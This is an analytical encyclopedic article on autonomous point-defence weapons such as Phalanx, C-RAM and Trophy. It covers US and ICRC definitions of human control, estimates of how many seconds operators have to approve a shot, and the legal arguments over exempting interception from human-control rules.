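# Autonomous Point-Defence Weapons and the Exception for Supervised Autonomous Modes

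## Point-defence weapons and human-control rules

Point-defence weapons protect a single place or platform, such as a ship, a base or a vehicle, by destroying or diverting incoming missiles, shells, rockets or drones. Area defence covers something larger, such as a city, a border or an army on the move. Most point-defence weapons combine a radar, a computer that distinguishes threats from everything else on the radar, and a gun or launcher that the computer aims. Many can also fire without a person approving the shot, so they are part of a long-running debate about how much control people should keep over weapons. Laws, military policies and draft treaties that require such control often make an exception for them, usually on condition that someone watches the weapon and can stop it.

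*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces the first automatic air-defence system, the Mark 56, to Bell Laboratories and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology during the Second World War. Radars and computers have improved since then, but the operating principle has stayed the same.

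When the radar detects an object, the computer compares its path and speed with limits that people set beforehand. Phalanx, an American naval gun, checks whether the object is getting closer, whether it will hit the ship if it stays on course, and how fast it is moving. The gun does not fire at objects that are slower or faster than the set limits, though the crew can change those limits by hand. When several objects qualify, the computer ranks them, and close-in guns generally engage the most imminent threat first. The system does not have to recognise an object as a missile, so any object with a qualifying path and speed can become a target.

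Point-defence weapons could also hit friendly or civilian aircraft. To prevent this, crews generally load the flight paths of known traffic into the system, so that it fires only in zones where an attack is safe. Larger missile-defence systems often add "identification friend or foe", an electronic challenge to which a reply can identify an aircraft as friendly. An aircraft that doesn't reply isn't necessarily hostile. Close-in guns seldom have this equipment.

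### The main families

Naval close-in guns are a ship's last defence against missiles that have got past everything else. Phalanx entered service in 1980. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a working paper by Scharre and Horowitz (2015) for the Center for a New American Security, puts the number of navies using it at 25. A smaller group, including the navies of the Netherlands, South Korea and Chile, uses the Dutch Goalkeeper for the same purpose. Russia's equivalent, the AK-630, is a six-barrelled 30 mm gun aimed by a radar mounted elsewhere on the ship. Phalanx can also fire at fast attack boats, so its possible targets include crewed vessels.

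Ship and land missile-defence systems fire interceptor missiles and reach much further. Aegis, in service since 1983, links a warship's radar, computers and weapons, and can attack as well as defend. Patriot is an American land-based system for use against aircraft and missiles. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where an incoming rocket is likely to land and uses that to determine whether the rocket is worth intercepting. Boulanin and Verbruggen class Iron Dome as area defence, which is strictly correct. Aegis can be point or area defence, depending on whether the warship is protecting itself or a whole fleet. A Patriot battery can also be either, depending on whether it is guarding one airfield or a city.

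The Centurion C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar) is a land-based version of the Phalanx used to protect bases. Unlike the ship's gun, it can engage only incoming projectiles. Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute this limit to the greater risk, on land, of hitting the wrong thing or injuring bystanders.

Active protection systems defend armoured vehicles much as close-in guns defend ships. Sensors on the hull detect an anti-tank missile or rocket, and the system fires a small rocket or a shotgun-like blast to break it up or knock it off course. Some systems use jamming instead. Russia introduced Arena in 1993. Israel fitted its Trophy system to Merkava tanks and used it in Gaza in 2014, where its forces reported far fewer armoured vehicle losses than in Lebanon in 2006. The explosive countermeasures can endanger anyone near the vehicle, though Trophy reportedly caused no civilian casualties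 in the 2014 fighting. Concern about this danger was one reason the United States, which pioneered the technology, had not formally fielded a system by 2017.

### Levels of autonomy

The most widely used terms for these weapons come from the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 directive of the same name. The directive classifies weapons mainly by the part a person plays in choosing targets, not by how sophisticated the machine is.

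A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only the targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. The standard example is a homing missile, in which the pilot selects a target aircraft and the missile steers itself to it. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous system designed to let an operator intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.

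Outside the Pentagon, people more often talk about a "loop". With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person before continuing. With a human on the loop, it continues by itself while a person monitors it and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene. Just Security's July 2026 article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches "in the loop" roughly to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones. "Out of the loop" then describes weapons such as the Israeli Harpy, which searches a wide area and dives into any enemy radar that fits its criteria.

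The loop terms match the Pentagon's categories only roughly, because the loop terms are mutually exclusive, while the Pentagon treats an operator-supervised weapon as a kind of autonomous weapon. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the full definition, which "includes, but is not limited to, operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems". A Phalanx firing on its own while a sailor watches the console is therefore an autonomous weapon under the US definition, even though the sailor can stop it, because the test is whether the gun can choose targets and fire after activation without more input.

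The same was true under the 2012 directive. According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023), the revision changed the definition only by dropping the word "human" before "operator", and it defines an operator as a person.

A single weapon can also operate at more than one level of human control. Air-defence systems typically have one mode in which the operator must approve each launch and another in which the system fires by itself under supervision. Boulanin and Verbruggen assume that close-in guns normally run in the supervised mode because they are the last line of defence, but add that public information on the rules of engagement is too limited for a detailed comparison. The choice of mode for Patriot and Iron Dome depends on the threat and the circumstances. Aegis crews reserve the fully automatic mode for defending the ship against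 anti-ship cruise missiles.

Active protection systems fit the scheme least well. All 17 models in SIPRI's data can carry out every step from detection to firing without a person, too quickly for anyone to approve or even supervise the shot. The crew can switch the system off, but that may not count as supervision.

Just Security argues that whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends as much on how its users choose to operate it as on its engineering. Its example is the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly complete a whole mission by itself, but whose operators make the final decision on each attack. The directive gives users' choices less weight when the autonomous mode is part of the intended design. It treats weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous, and counts a weapon as semi-autonomous for review purposes only if it has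 no mode "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". On this reading, a close-in gun with an automatic setting for emergencies is an autonomous weapon even if it normally waits for approval.

These definitions may change. A White House memorandum in 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

### How common they are

In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that used or were developing defensive weapons with a supervised autonomous mode. They ranged from the United States, Russia and China to Bahrain, Chile and New Zealand. SIPRI's 2017 dataset included at least 89 countries with automatic air-defence systems, 63 of which had more than one type. SIPRI found only ten countries that had developed or bought armoured vehicles with active protection systems.

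The gap between 30 and 89 mostly reflects what SIPRI counted rather than two years of arms purchases. SIPRI included air defence systems of every range, even those it called "semi-automatic", and the oldest model still in use was a Soviet missile system from 1957. The 89 is therefore too broad a count of countries with supervised point defence. The 30 is closer, but it is based on a selection of examples and combines countries that own such systems with countries that develop them. Both figures are also about a decade old.

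A more recent account comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the body that promotes the laws of war. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper of October 2025 reissued in 2026, gives no count of countries. It does describe close-in guns and active protection systems as weapons that militaries have used for years, and it reports that a human operator supervises almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. (Mines are the large exception.)

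### Human-control rules and two ways around them

A human-control rule is any law, policy or proposed treaty clause that requires human judgement or control over a weapon's use of force. These rules vary widely in how much human involvement they require. The Pentagon requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), a briefing for members of the US Congress, explains that people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it manually. Those decisions can let the machine take individual shots. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that Pentagon officials and world leaders keep citing an American requirement for a human in the loop that does not exist. Other proposals use the phrase "meaningful human control",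 whose meaning is no more settled.

A rule that required a person to approve every target would prohibit the use of Phalanx in its supervised mode. Few governments that own such guns are likely to accept that, and Scharre and Horowitz argue that they shouldn't have to. In their view, a rule that covers weapons that militaries have used widely for decades "without significant concerns" almost certainly fails to capture what is new about autonomy. That argument depends on the weapons' record being as good as they suggest, but it explains why people who write human-control rules usually look for one of two ways to allow point defence.

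One way to exempt supervised point-defence guns is to define the banned or regulated weapon so that they fall outside the definition. The Congressional Research Service's briefing, for example, treats "lethal autonomous weapon systems" as weapons with a human out of the loop, as distinct from supervised ones. It therefore reports that the United States is not known to have any in its inventory, although the US Navy has had Phalanx for more than forty years. The briefing takes its definition from the Pentagon directive, but the directive's own wording classes supervised weapons as autonomous, so Phalanx is included under the directive and excluded under the briefing.

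The other is conditional permission, which keeps the gun inside the category but allows it on stated terms. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's 2012 directive, supervised autonomous weapons "may be used" for local defence against time-critical attacks (too fast for a person to approve each shot) or saturation attacks (too many incoming weapons for people to handle one at a time), but never to select humans as targets. The 2023 text exempts such weapons from an extra review by senior officials, on similar conditions, but still applies the general requirement of human judgement to them.

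The ICRC takes the same approach, with stricter terms. It counts close-in guns and active protection systems as autonomous weapons. It calls for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and put limits on the rest. The limits would cover the type of target, how long and over what area the weapon operates, and whether civilians are present, and a person would have to be able to intervene in time. A warship's gun firing at missiles on the open sea would probably meet these limits, but a C-RAM gun protecting a base on the edge of a town might not, because the ICRC wants to confine these weapons to situations without civilians or civilian objects.

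The choice between excluding defensive systems by definition and permitting them under conditions matters most when the use of a weapon changes. Suppose a navy turns its close-in guns on crewed boats, or assigns one sailor to watch a dozen guns. If the definition excludes "defensive systems" without conditions, the guns stay outside the rule and nobody has to justify the change. Under conditional permission, the new use may break one of the terms, and the navy then needs fresh approval or has to stop. Conditional permission also requires someone to check whether the terms are being met, and the government has to admit that it already fields autonomous weapons.

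Drafters can combine an exclusion with a condition. For example, a definition may leave out only weapons "under human supervision", and the dispute is then over what counts as supervision.

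## How much time a person has before the weapon must fire

The usual reason for letting a point-defence weapon fire by itself is that a person would be too slow. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article for the US Navy, describes these weapons as built for automated responses "that exceed human reaction times". That reason is plainly right for some attacks, but others leave a person half a minute or more, which is long enough to approve a shot. The time depends on how far away the sensors detect the threat, how fast it moves, how close it can safely come, and how long the weapon needs to track and hit it.

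### One engagement, step by step

Phalanx is a well-documented example. According to GulfLINK, a US Defense Department site, the gun handles on its own a series of jobs usually split among separate systems, from searching for targets to ceasing fire. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, gives a rough distance for each stage. The times below follow from those distances for a missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little under the speed of sound.

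The upper of Phalanx's two radars searches for targets, turning 90 times a minute, and detects an incoming missile at about 10 nautical miles (18.5 km). People do more before this search stage than during it. The crew must already have loaded the gun, switched it on and put it in automatic mode, and the captain must have judged that automatic fire is acceptable in that stretch of sea.

After detection, the computer starts a track, a running estimate of the object's position, speed and course. It then compares the track with preset limits to classify the object as a threat or not. Phalanx does not read friend-or-foe signals, but at this stage an officer in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship, may know from other radars or the radio that the object is a friendly aircraft, and can hold fire.

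If there are several threats, the computer ranks them and can process up to six at a time. An officer might prefer a different order, for instance if another ship is already dealing with one of the missiles.

At about 5 nautical miles (9.3 km), about 31 seconds after detection, the second radar locks on to the target. The computer then calculates the firing solution, which is where to point the gun so that the shells hit the missile. No person could do this calculation in time, but a person can decide whether to use the result. In manual mode, the console displays a recommendation to fire, and the gun fires only when the operator orders it to. In automatic mode, the gun fires without an order, though the operator can override it.

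The gun opens fire at about 2 nautical miles (3.7 km), 49 seconds after detection and 12 seconds before the missile would hit. That distance is well beyond the gun's maximum effective range of 1,490 metres, but the missile is still approaching, and the radar tracks the shells so that the computer can correct the aim during the burst. A person can stop the gun at this point but cannot stop shells already fired.

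The last step is the damage check, in which the computer counts the missile as destroyed if it disappears from the radar or if its speed and direction change abruptly as it breaks up. The gun then turns to the next threat or stops. Newer versions have a thermal camera, so an operator could compare the radar's result with an image, but would have only seconds before a surviving missile arrived.

Against a missile flying at 850 metres per second, about two and a half times the speed of sound, the time from detection to opening fire shrinks from 49 seconds to 17.

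C-RAM uses the same gun on land, but people do more of the work in advance. The system attacks only inside zones based on known flight paths, so much of the sorting of friend from threat happens before anyone fires a mortar. According to the ICRC's report on a 2016 expert meeting, a commander decides when to activate the system, watches it while it is on and can switch it off. When participants asked whether the speed of such weapons left enough time for a person to intervene, a speaker replied that C-RAM operated only for limited periods. Limiting those periods reduces how often the problem arises, but the speaker's answer did not include how many seconds the operator has.

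On a vehicle, an active protection system such as Trophy completes the same steps in a fraction of a second, so the crew effectively decides only whether to have it switched on.

### Calculating the time left

A simple formula gives the longest time a person could take to approve a shot:

time for a human decision = (detection range − range of the last useful intercept) ÷ missile speed − tracking time − interceptor flight time

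The last useful intercept is the closest point to the ship at which destroying the missile still protects it. Any nearer, and the wreckage may hit the ship. The total time available is the distance between the point of detection and the last useful intercept, divided by the missile's speed. Tracking takes some of that time, because a person cannot approve an engagement until the system has a track. The flight of the shells or interceptor takes more, because the weapon must fire early enough for them to reach the missile by the last useful intercept.

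The curve of the Earth limits the range at which radar can detect a sea-skimming missile. The radar horizon in kilometres is roughly 4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height), with both heights in metres. The factor 4.12 allows for the slight bending of radar waves in a normal atmosphere. For an antenna 20 metres up and a missile at 5 metres, the horizon is about 27.6 km.

The table assumes that the last useful intercept is at 1.5 km, close to the effective range of Phalanx. It allows four seconds for tracking, which is six turns of the search radar, and two seconds for the shells to reach the target. The shells leave the gun at 1,113 metres per second and then slow down. The assumed range and times are illustrative.

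| Threat | Detection range | Speed | Time until last useful intercept | Time for a human decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsonic missile, seen at the radar horizon | 27.6 km | 300 m/s | 87 s | 81 s |
| Supersonic missile, seen at the radar horizon | 27.6 km | 850 m/s | 31 s | 25 s |
| Subsonic missile, seen by Phalanx's own radar | 18.5 km | 300 m/s | 57 s | 51 s |
| Supersonic missile, seen by Phalanx's own radar | 18.5 km | 850 m/s | 20 s | 14 s |
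| Subsonic missile, detected late | 6 km | 300 m/s | 15 s | 9 s |
| Supersonic missile, detected late | 6 km | 850 m/s | 5 s | none |
| Slow attack drone | 10 km | 50 m/s | 170 s | 164 s |

Late detection can reduce the time available more than high speed does. A subsonic missile first seen at 6 km leaves less time than a supersonic one seen at the horizon. If a supersonic missile is first seen at 6 km, the time left for a person is slightly below zero, so even a fully automatic gun would miss the last useful intercept unless it tracked faster than the table assumes.

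Changing the assumptions matters much more in the lower rows than in the upper ones. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the British Rapier missile system takes six seconds from detection to launch. Allowing six seconds for tracking instead of four would cut the time in every row by two seconds, which is trivial in the 81-second case but almost a quarter of the time in the nine-second case. Letting the incoming missile get as close as 500 metres would add about three seconds if it is subsonic and about one if it is supersonic.

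The formula gives an upper limit, and a crew would not want to use all of it, because waiting until the last moment leaves the gun only one chance to hit. If the crew wants Phalanx to open fire at its normal range of 3.7 km, the time available after the gun's own radar detects the missile falls from 51 seconds to 45 for the subsonic missile, and from 14 to 13 for the supersonic one.

The crew can also start deciding before Phalanx detects the missile. Phalanx can take information from Aegis, and a ship's main radar may detect a subsonic missile at the horizon, half a minute before it comes within range of the gun's own radar. By then the crew may have fired longer-range interceptors at it, in which case someone has already judged it hostile and could approve the close-in shot in advance. In a narrow strait, however, the launcher may be nearer than the radar horizon, and the distance to the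 launcher then limits the warning time.

Mortar fire on a base allows an amount of time between those in the missile cases. A mortar shell fired at 45 degrees to land 4 km away is in the air for about 29 seconds, ignoring air resistance. Suppose the radar detects it five seconds after firing, the gun must hit it at least 1.5 km away, and tracking and the flight of the gun's own rounds again take six seconds. The operator then has roughly nine seconds. That is enough to press a button but hardly enough to check the sky for a helicopter, so it makes sense that C-RAM's users map aircraft flight paths beforehand.

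Vehicles have far less time. Suppose a system must stop a rocket-propelled grenade at least 5 metres from the hull. If the grenade is fired from 50 metres away and averages 200 metres per second, it would cover those 45 metres in 0.225 seconds, and the system would need part of that time for tracking and for the countermeasure's flight. A person takes about 0.225 seconds just to press a button when a light comes on, so nobody could decide in time whether to fire.

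Boulanin and Verbruggen cite an estimate that supports the same conclusion. A protection system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds, not much slower than that human reflex, could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was launched from at least 400 metres away. A system that reacts in half a millisecond could stop one launched from within 10 metres. (At 300 metres per second, a missile covers only 90 metres in 300 milliseconds, so the 400-metre figure must include more than the reaction time or be based on a much faster missile.) But an anti-tank missile fired from 3 km away at 300 metres per second takes ten seconds to arrive, so a crew could in principle approve the response if the sensors detected the launch.

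So a rule that required approval of every shot would make active protection useless at close range, and would sometimes keep a ship's gun from firing in time. But some attacks that navies and manufacturers describe as urgent leave enough time for approval. The drone in the table leaves more than two and a half minutes, so a single drone like that is not a time-critical attack, even if the same ship might face a supersonic missile an hour later.

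### When many arrive at once

Slow incoming weapons can still overwhelm a crew if enough of them arrive at once. If one person has to approve each shot, the number of targets multiplied by the seconds per decision must not exceed the time available. At ten seconds per decision, the 81 seconds in the first row of the table are enough for eight subsonic missiles, and the 25 seconds in the second row are enough for two supersonic ones. Six missiles would take 60 seconds, which is possible if they are subsonic and the ship detects them at the horizon, but too long if the first warning comes from Phalanx's own radar.

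The calculation assumes that one person decides on each target separately. A navy can instead divide the targets between two officers, or let one officer approve a whole group at once, such as every missile in a salvo from the same direction. The Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon already allows group approval, since it covers "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A saturation attack can therefore leave too little time to approve each shot separately but enough to approve targets in groups.

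Whether an attack is a saturation attack depends as much on the spacing of the incoming weapons as on their number. Task & Purpose (2023) reported that in October 2023 the destroyer USS Carney fired on four cruise missiles and 15 drones off Yemen. The action lasted nine hours, an average of one target every 28 minutes. Some of the 19 may have arrived close together, but the total is no reason to think the crew lacked time to consider each one.

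A gun that fires automatically is still limited by its ammunition and the time it has to engage each missile. According to NavWeaps' figures, a Phalanx with 1,550 rounds, firing 4,500 a minute, empties its magazine in about 21 seconds. A subsonic missile takes about seven seconds to fly from the point where the gun opens fire to the last useful intercept. If each burst lasts three seconds, the gun has time to engage only two of six missiles that arrive together. Ajey Lele, a retired Indian group captain, said at the ICRC's 2016 meeting that missile defences also become less effective in a saturation raid, even against the ballistic missiles they handle best.

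### Published times from real interceptions

The most detailed public figures come from the Red Sea, where the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, began attacking ships in late 2023. Their weapons included anti-ship ballistic missiles, which no one had used in combat before. In Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*, from a February 2024 CBS *60 Minutes* report, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper says these missiles travel at about Mach 5, or 3,000 miles an hour. He says a destroyer captain has "about 9 to 15 seconds" to decide whether to shoot one down. Commander Justin Smith of USS Mason gives the same estimate and adds that the ship detects the missile when it is one to two minutes away.

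At that speed, a ballistic missile travels 80 to 160 km in one to two minutes. It climbs high above the horizon, so a ship can detect it much further away than a sea-skimmer. The minute or two of warning leaves 9 to 15 seconds for the decision, presumably because tracking and the interceptor's flight take up most of the rest.

USS Carney's captain gave a similar figure after the ship came home in May 2024. In Navy Times' *Inside the USS Carney’s harrowing and unprecedented deployment*, he describes these engagements as lasting "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish. He may have meant the whole engagement, whereas Cooper meant only the captain's decision, so the two ranges may not measure the same thing. Both come from interviews, not recorded engagement times.

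Even so, they count against the claim that fast missiles leave no time for approval. The missiles were among the fastest weapons ever fired at a warship, and the officers say a captain still decided whether to shoot. Nine seconds was long enough for a trained crew to keep a person in the loop, though it may be too short for good judgement.

The best-known close call involved a slower missile. CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East, announced that USS Gravely had shot down one anti-ship cruise missile at about 11:30 pm on 30 January 2024, with no damage or injuries, but did not say how close the missile had come. Bertrand (2024) reported for CNN, in *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*, that it came within a mile of the ship, closer than any earlier Houthi attack on a US warship, and that destroyers had intercepted earlier missiles of this kind at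 eight miles or more. According to a Navy Times report carried by Military Times (2024), a senior defence official confirmed that the ship had used its Phalanx but would not say why its longer-range weapons had not stopped the missile first.

Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, gives a likely speed of around 1,100 km/h, or 306 metres per second. At that speed, a missile one mile (1.6 km) away is about five seconds from impact, and one eight miles away is about 42 seconds away. The missile came within about five seconds of hitting the ship, but the crew's time to decide began when the radar detected it. If the radar detected it at the horizon, the crew may have had more than a minute. If the radar first detected it at 6 km, they had less than ten seconds. None of these accounts gives the detection range or says whether the gun was in automatic mode,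 so the incident is consistent with either possibility.

The 2026 war with Iran produced many more interceptions but hardly any public data on their timing. CENTCOM (2026) reported that on 7 May Iranian forces attacked three US destroyers in the Strait of Hormuz with missiles, drones and small boats and hit none of them. A mixed attack in narrow water is about the strongest case for automatic fire, but the statement doesn't give the number of weapons or the interval between them. *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026) reports that USS Spruance destroyed twelve drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles during its deployment. *After 40 days of combat, Navy destroyer returns home* (Hlad, 2026) reports that another destroyer, USS Frank E. Petersen Jr., fought off "scores" of missiles and drones.

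These totals show that the threat is real and that the defences often work. To show how often the crews had no time to approve a shot, the US Navy would have to publish when each ship detected the threat, when it fired, and which mode the weapon was in.

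## Why interception is treated differently from attack

Besides the lack of time, supporters of treating interception differently cite what the weapon shoots at, where it operates, what it responds to, how reliably it can recognise a threat, and how long navies have used it. These arguments need to be considered separately because each would justify an exception of a different scope.

### No person is fast enough

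Scharre and Horowitz base the necessity argument on attacks that leave no time for a person to approve each shot. To defend the people under attack effectively, the weapon has to be able to fire without that approval.

Only some attacks are too fast for a human operator to answer. A bigger weakness of the argument from speed is that a commander planning an offensive could make almost the same argument. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), lawyers at the US Naval War College, come close to making it in *Out of the Loop*. They predict that combat in general may become too fast for human operators, and that a force without fully autonomous weapons will lose the initiative to one that has them. If speed were enough to justify the exception, a missile that chose its own target from an enemy fleet would qualify as easily as Phalanx.

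Defenders usually have less control over timing than attackers, but this is a difference of degree. The enemy decides when a missile arrives, whereas a force planning an attack can usually wait, look again or call it off. However, a commander hunting a mobile missile launcher is also short of time, because the launcher may stay in the open for only a few minutes. To keep offensive weapons out of the exception, its supporters therefore need a further premise about the target or about what the weapon is protecting.

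Necessity also requires that there be no adequate alternative. The ICRC argues that a military cannot choose a weapon too fast for human intervention and then use its speed as an excuse for skipping precautions. The law may require the military to use a different weapon if that weapon would let a person intervene and so reduce civilian harm, and if using it is practicable in the circumstances. A ship with a missile five seconds away has no slower option, but it had one earlier if it could have hit the missile further out with an interceptor that an officer had approved.

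Some alternatives destroy nothing. Scharre and Horowitz think that the automatic release of flares or chaff, which confuse a missile's sensors, raises few, if any, concerns. On land, the radar that aims a gun can also warn people to take shelter. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) cites reports that 22 C-RAM systems had made more than 100 interceptions and given troops more than 2,000 warnings. Flares and warnings cannot always replace the gun, but a commander who claims necessity should be able to explain why they were not enough.

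### The target is an object

On this argument, the worst thing an autonomous weapon could do is kill someone without a human decision. Shooting down a missile or a mortar shell does not raise this problem because the target is not a person. Scharre and Horowitz write that existing supervised systems "only target objects (missiles, rockets or aircraft), not people".

The word "aircraft" is a problem because most military aircraft have carried people. Newer versions of Phalanx can engage boats and, according to Human Rights Watch, helicopters. All of these are "materiel", meaning military objects, so a rule that forbids a weapon from selecting humans as targets but permits materiel targets lets it shoot down a helicopter with people aboard.

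Whether this defeats the argument depends on why the distinction between people and objects matters. If the concern is that no machine should take a life without a human decision, firing at a crewed helicopter counts as attacking people. *Losing Humanity* rests partly on this kind of concern, since it treats human compassion as a check on killing. Compassion may affect a decision to fire at a damaged crewed aircraft that is turning back, but not a decision to destroy a mortar shell.

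The ICRC instead draws the line by how stable a target's legal status is. Under the law of war, an object is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A hotel can qualify while troops are staying in it and stop qualifying when they leave. Missiles, military radars, tanks, fighter jets and warships contribute to military action by their nature, so a commander who switches on an autonomous weapon can be fairly sure that such a target will still be lawful when the weapon fires.

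People's status is much less stable. A soldier can become a protected person within seconds by surrendering or being wounded, and sensors may not tell a soldier who is laying down a rifle from one who is about to fire it. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people rests on this difference. (The law on landmines already makes a similar distinction: a treaty bans mines that a person sets off, but no equivalent ban covers anti-vehicle mines, which can also kill the people inside.)

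The ICRC's reasoning therefore makes crewed fighters and warships permitted targets, and its list of objects that are military by nature includes both. This is consistent, because its paper sets the ethical objections aside to deal with the law. But it means that "objects only" is a rule for telling lawful targets from unlawful ones, and a machine that follows it may still kill people.

Defenders of the wider reading can reply that the law already permits killing an enemy aircrew, and that a human decision may add less than people think. Scharre and Horowitz describe a pilot firing at an aircraft beyond visual range, with no picture of the target and only computer data on its speed, height and identification signals. Even so, the pilot can weigh that information against the wider situation and decide not to fire.

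Time pressure is a weak reason to allow automatic fire on crewed targets. By the radar formula used earlier, an antenna 20 metres up can detect a jet at an altitude of 50 metres from about 48 km away. At 250 metres per second, the jet needs more than three minutes to cover that distance. A boat doing 40 knots takes more than a minute and a half to cover two kilometres. There will be exceptions, especially in narrow waters, but confining automatic fire to uncrewed targets would weaken most ships' defences only slightly. Aircrews would still face some danger, because a system can mistake an aircraft for a missile, as American Patriot batteries did in 2003.

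### The surroundings are bounded

A point-defence weapon operates around one known place, often for a limited time and with few civilians within its reach. A commander can therefore judge in advance whether everything it might do is acceptable.

This argument closely fits the ICRC's account of the law, in which an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it, because nobody makes a further decision before it fires. The commander must be satisfied that every shot the weapon might take would be lawful, at any target and anywhere in the area, for as long as it is on. That is feasible for a gun on a ship in an empty sea, but probably not for a weapon that roams over a province for six hours, because too much can change.

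Schmitt and Thurnher take the same premise further, arguing that even a weapon wholly unable to tell civilians from soldiers can be lawful where there are no civilians to hit. Their examples are attacks on a tank formation in remote desert and on warships on the high seas far from shipping routes. The absence of civilians therefore justifies more than interception, but only where no civilians appear.

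Human Rights Watch uses a version of the argument to keep point defence out of its proposed ban. In 2012 it borrowed a distinction from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who calls a machine "automatic" if it carries out a pre-programmed sequence in a structured environment, like a robot arm painting a car, and "autonomous" if it operates in an open environment. It classed Phalanx, C-RAM and Iron Dome as automatic, though it called them a step towards full autonomy and wanted them studied further. Its *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) stated more firmly that the organisation did not envisage the ban covering supervised defences of this kind.

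That distinction is hard to maintain. Scharre and Horowitz point out that there is no clear boundary between "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous", and that people disagree about how to classify a given machine. The sky over a war is also far less orderly than a car factory. *Losing Humanity* defines automatic defences as systems that respond to an incoming munition, so a Phalanx firing at a helicopter or a gunboat falls outside the definition meant to exempt it. The report also calls these weapons "stationary", although a warship can sail from open ocean into a crowded strait in a few hours with the same gun in the same mode.

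Falling shells and debris can endanger people even when the target area is empty. A three-second burst from Phalanx can fire 225 shells, most of which will not hit anything in the air. At sea they usually fall into the water. On land, C-RAM uses rounds that destroy themselves in flight, which reduces the danger but still leaves fragments. A successful interception also brings down pieces of the incoming weapon, and Human Rights Watch warns that this shrapnel can injure civilians in populated areas.

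A defender can justify interception by arguing that the shell would have landed anyway, probably with its explosive intact. This argument is good when the shell is heading for a crowded barracks, but it is poor when the target is an empty field next to a town, because interception could move the danger to the houses. Iron Dome's calculation of where a rocket will land helps distinguish these cases. A system that fires at everything on a threatening path, without estimating what the impact would do, gives the commander less information for making that distinction.

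The law takes account of falling debris. The ICRC's casebook on the law of war notes that the treaty rules protecting civilians apply to air operations that may affect people on land. *Losing Humanity* was concerned with harm to civilians near the defended base, who are often the defender's own population or people under its control. *The redirection of attacks by defending forces* (2021) examines the defender's separate duty to take precautions to protect these people against the effects of enemy attacks. It adds that falling debris may engage the state's duty under human rights law to protect life. These duties don't forbid interception, but they make it wrong to treat a shot as harmless to civilians merely because it was aimed at a missile.

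### An attack is already under way

For many people, the most natural argument is that the incoming weapon is already an act of violence and destroying it protects lives. Holding fire is usually the safe choice when attacking, but when defending it may lead to deaths. On this argument, the defender should therefore have more freedom to let a machine act.

Scharre and Horowitz note that automated missile defences can protect civilians as well as troops. In 2012 the Pentagon credited Iron Dome with stopping scores of missiles that would have killed Israeli civilians. Human Rights Watch, which quotes that figure, thinks automatic defences seem less dangerous because they destroy munitions rather than launch offensives.

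The law on attacks does not treat defensive fire differently. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that contains the main rules on conducting attacks, defines them in Article 49(1) as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". The ICRC concludes that every strike by an autonomous weapon must comply with the rules on attacks. Those rules apply even when a gun is protecting a ship, and they require the people responsible to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm, and take feasible precautions.

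The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied the definition in 2001, when it tried Dario Kordić and Mario Čerkez for crimes in Bosnia. In a passage reproduced by Case Matrix Network, it held that who first used force is irrelevant to whether an attack on civilians was unlawful. This is because the law of war binds both sides equally, regardless of who started the fighting. A separate body of law, including the United Nations Charter, governs whether a state may use force in self-defence. The Charter's phrase "armed attack" concerns that separate question. Confusing it with "attack" in the Protocol gives the false impression that "defensive" is a legal category.

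There is some debate about how far the Protocol's definition of "attack" extends. The Lieber Institute's *The Definition of an “Attack” under the Law of Armed Conflict* argues that lawyers should look beyond Article 49, because the rules protecting particular people and objects also use the word. That could complicate its meaning elsewhere, but Article 49's words "in offence or in defence" are clear enough. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but Schmitt and Thurnher accept that most of its rules on attacks also bind non-members as customary law.

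Supporters of the exception can concede all this and still argue that governments are free to create a "defensive" category in a new rule, whatever the old law says. They can also argue that existing law gives weight to the defender's position in other ways. It requires only feasible precautions, and far fewer are feasible in ten seconds than in ten days. Saving a ship and its crew is also a large and immediate military advantage to weigh against any expected civilian harm.

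But "defensive" is hard to define, even as a policy category. A system such as Trophy may protect a tank that is leading an invasion, and a warship can shoot down missiles while launching its own. *The redirection of attacks by defending forces* argues that a defender that takes control of an incoming missile and sends it back towards the enemy would itself be carrying out an attack. An exception for whatever a force does to protect itself would exclude very little.

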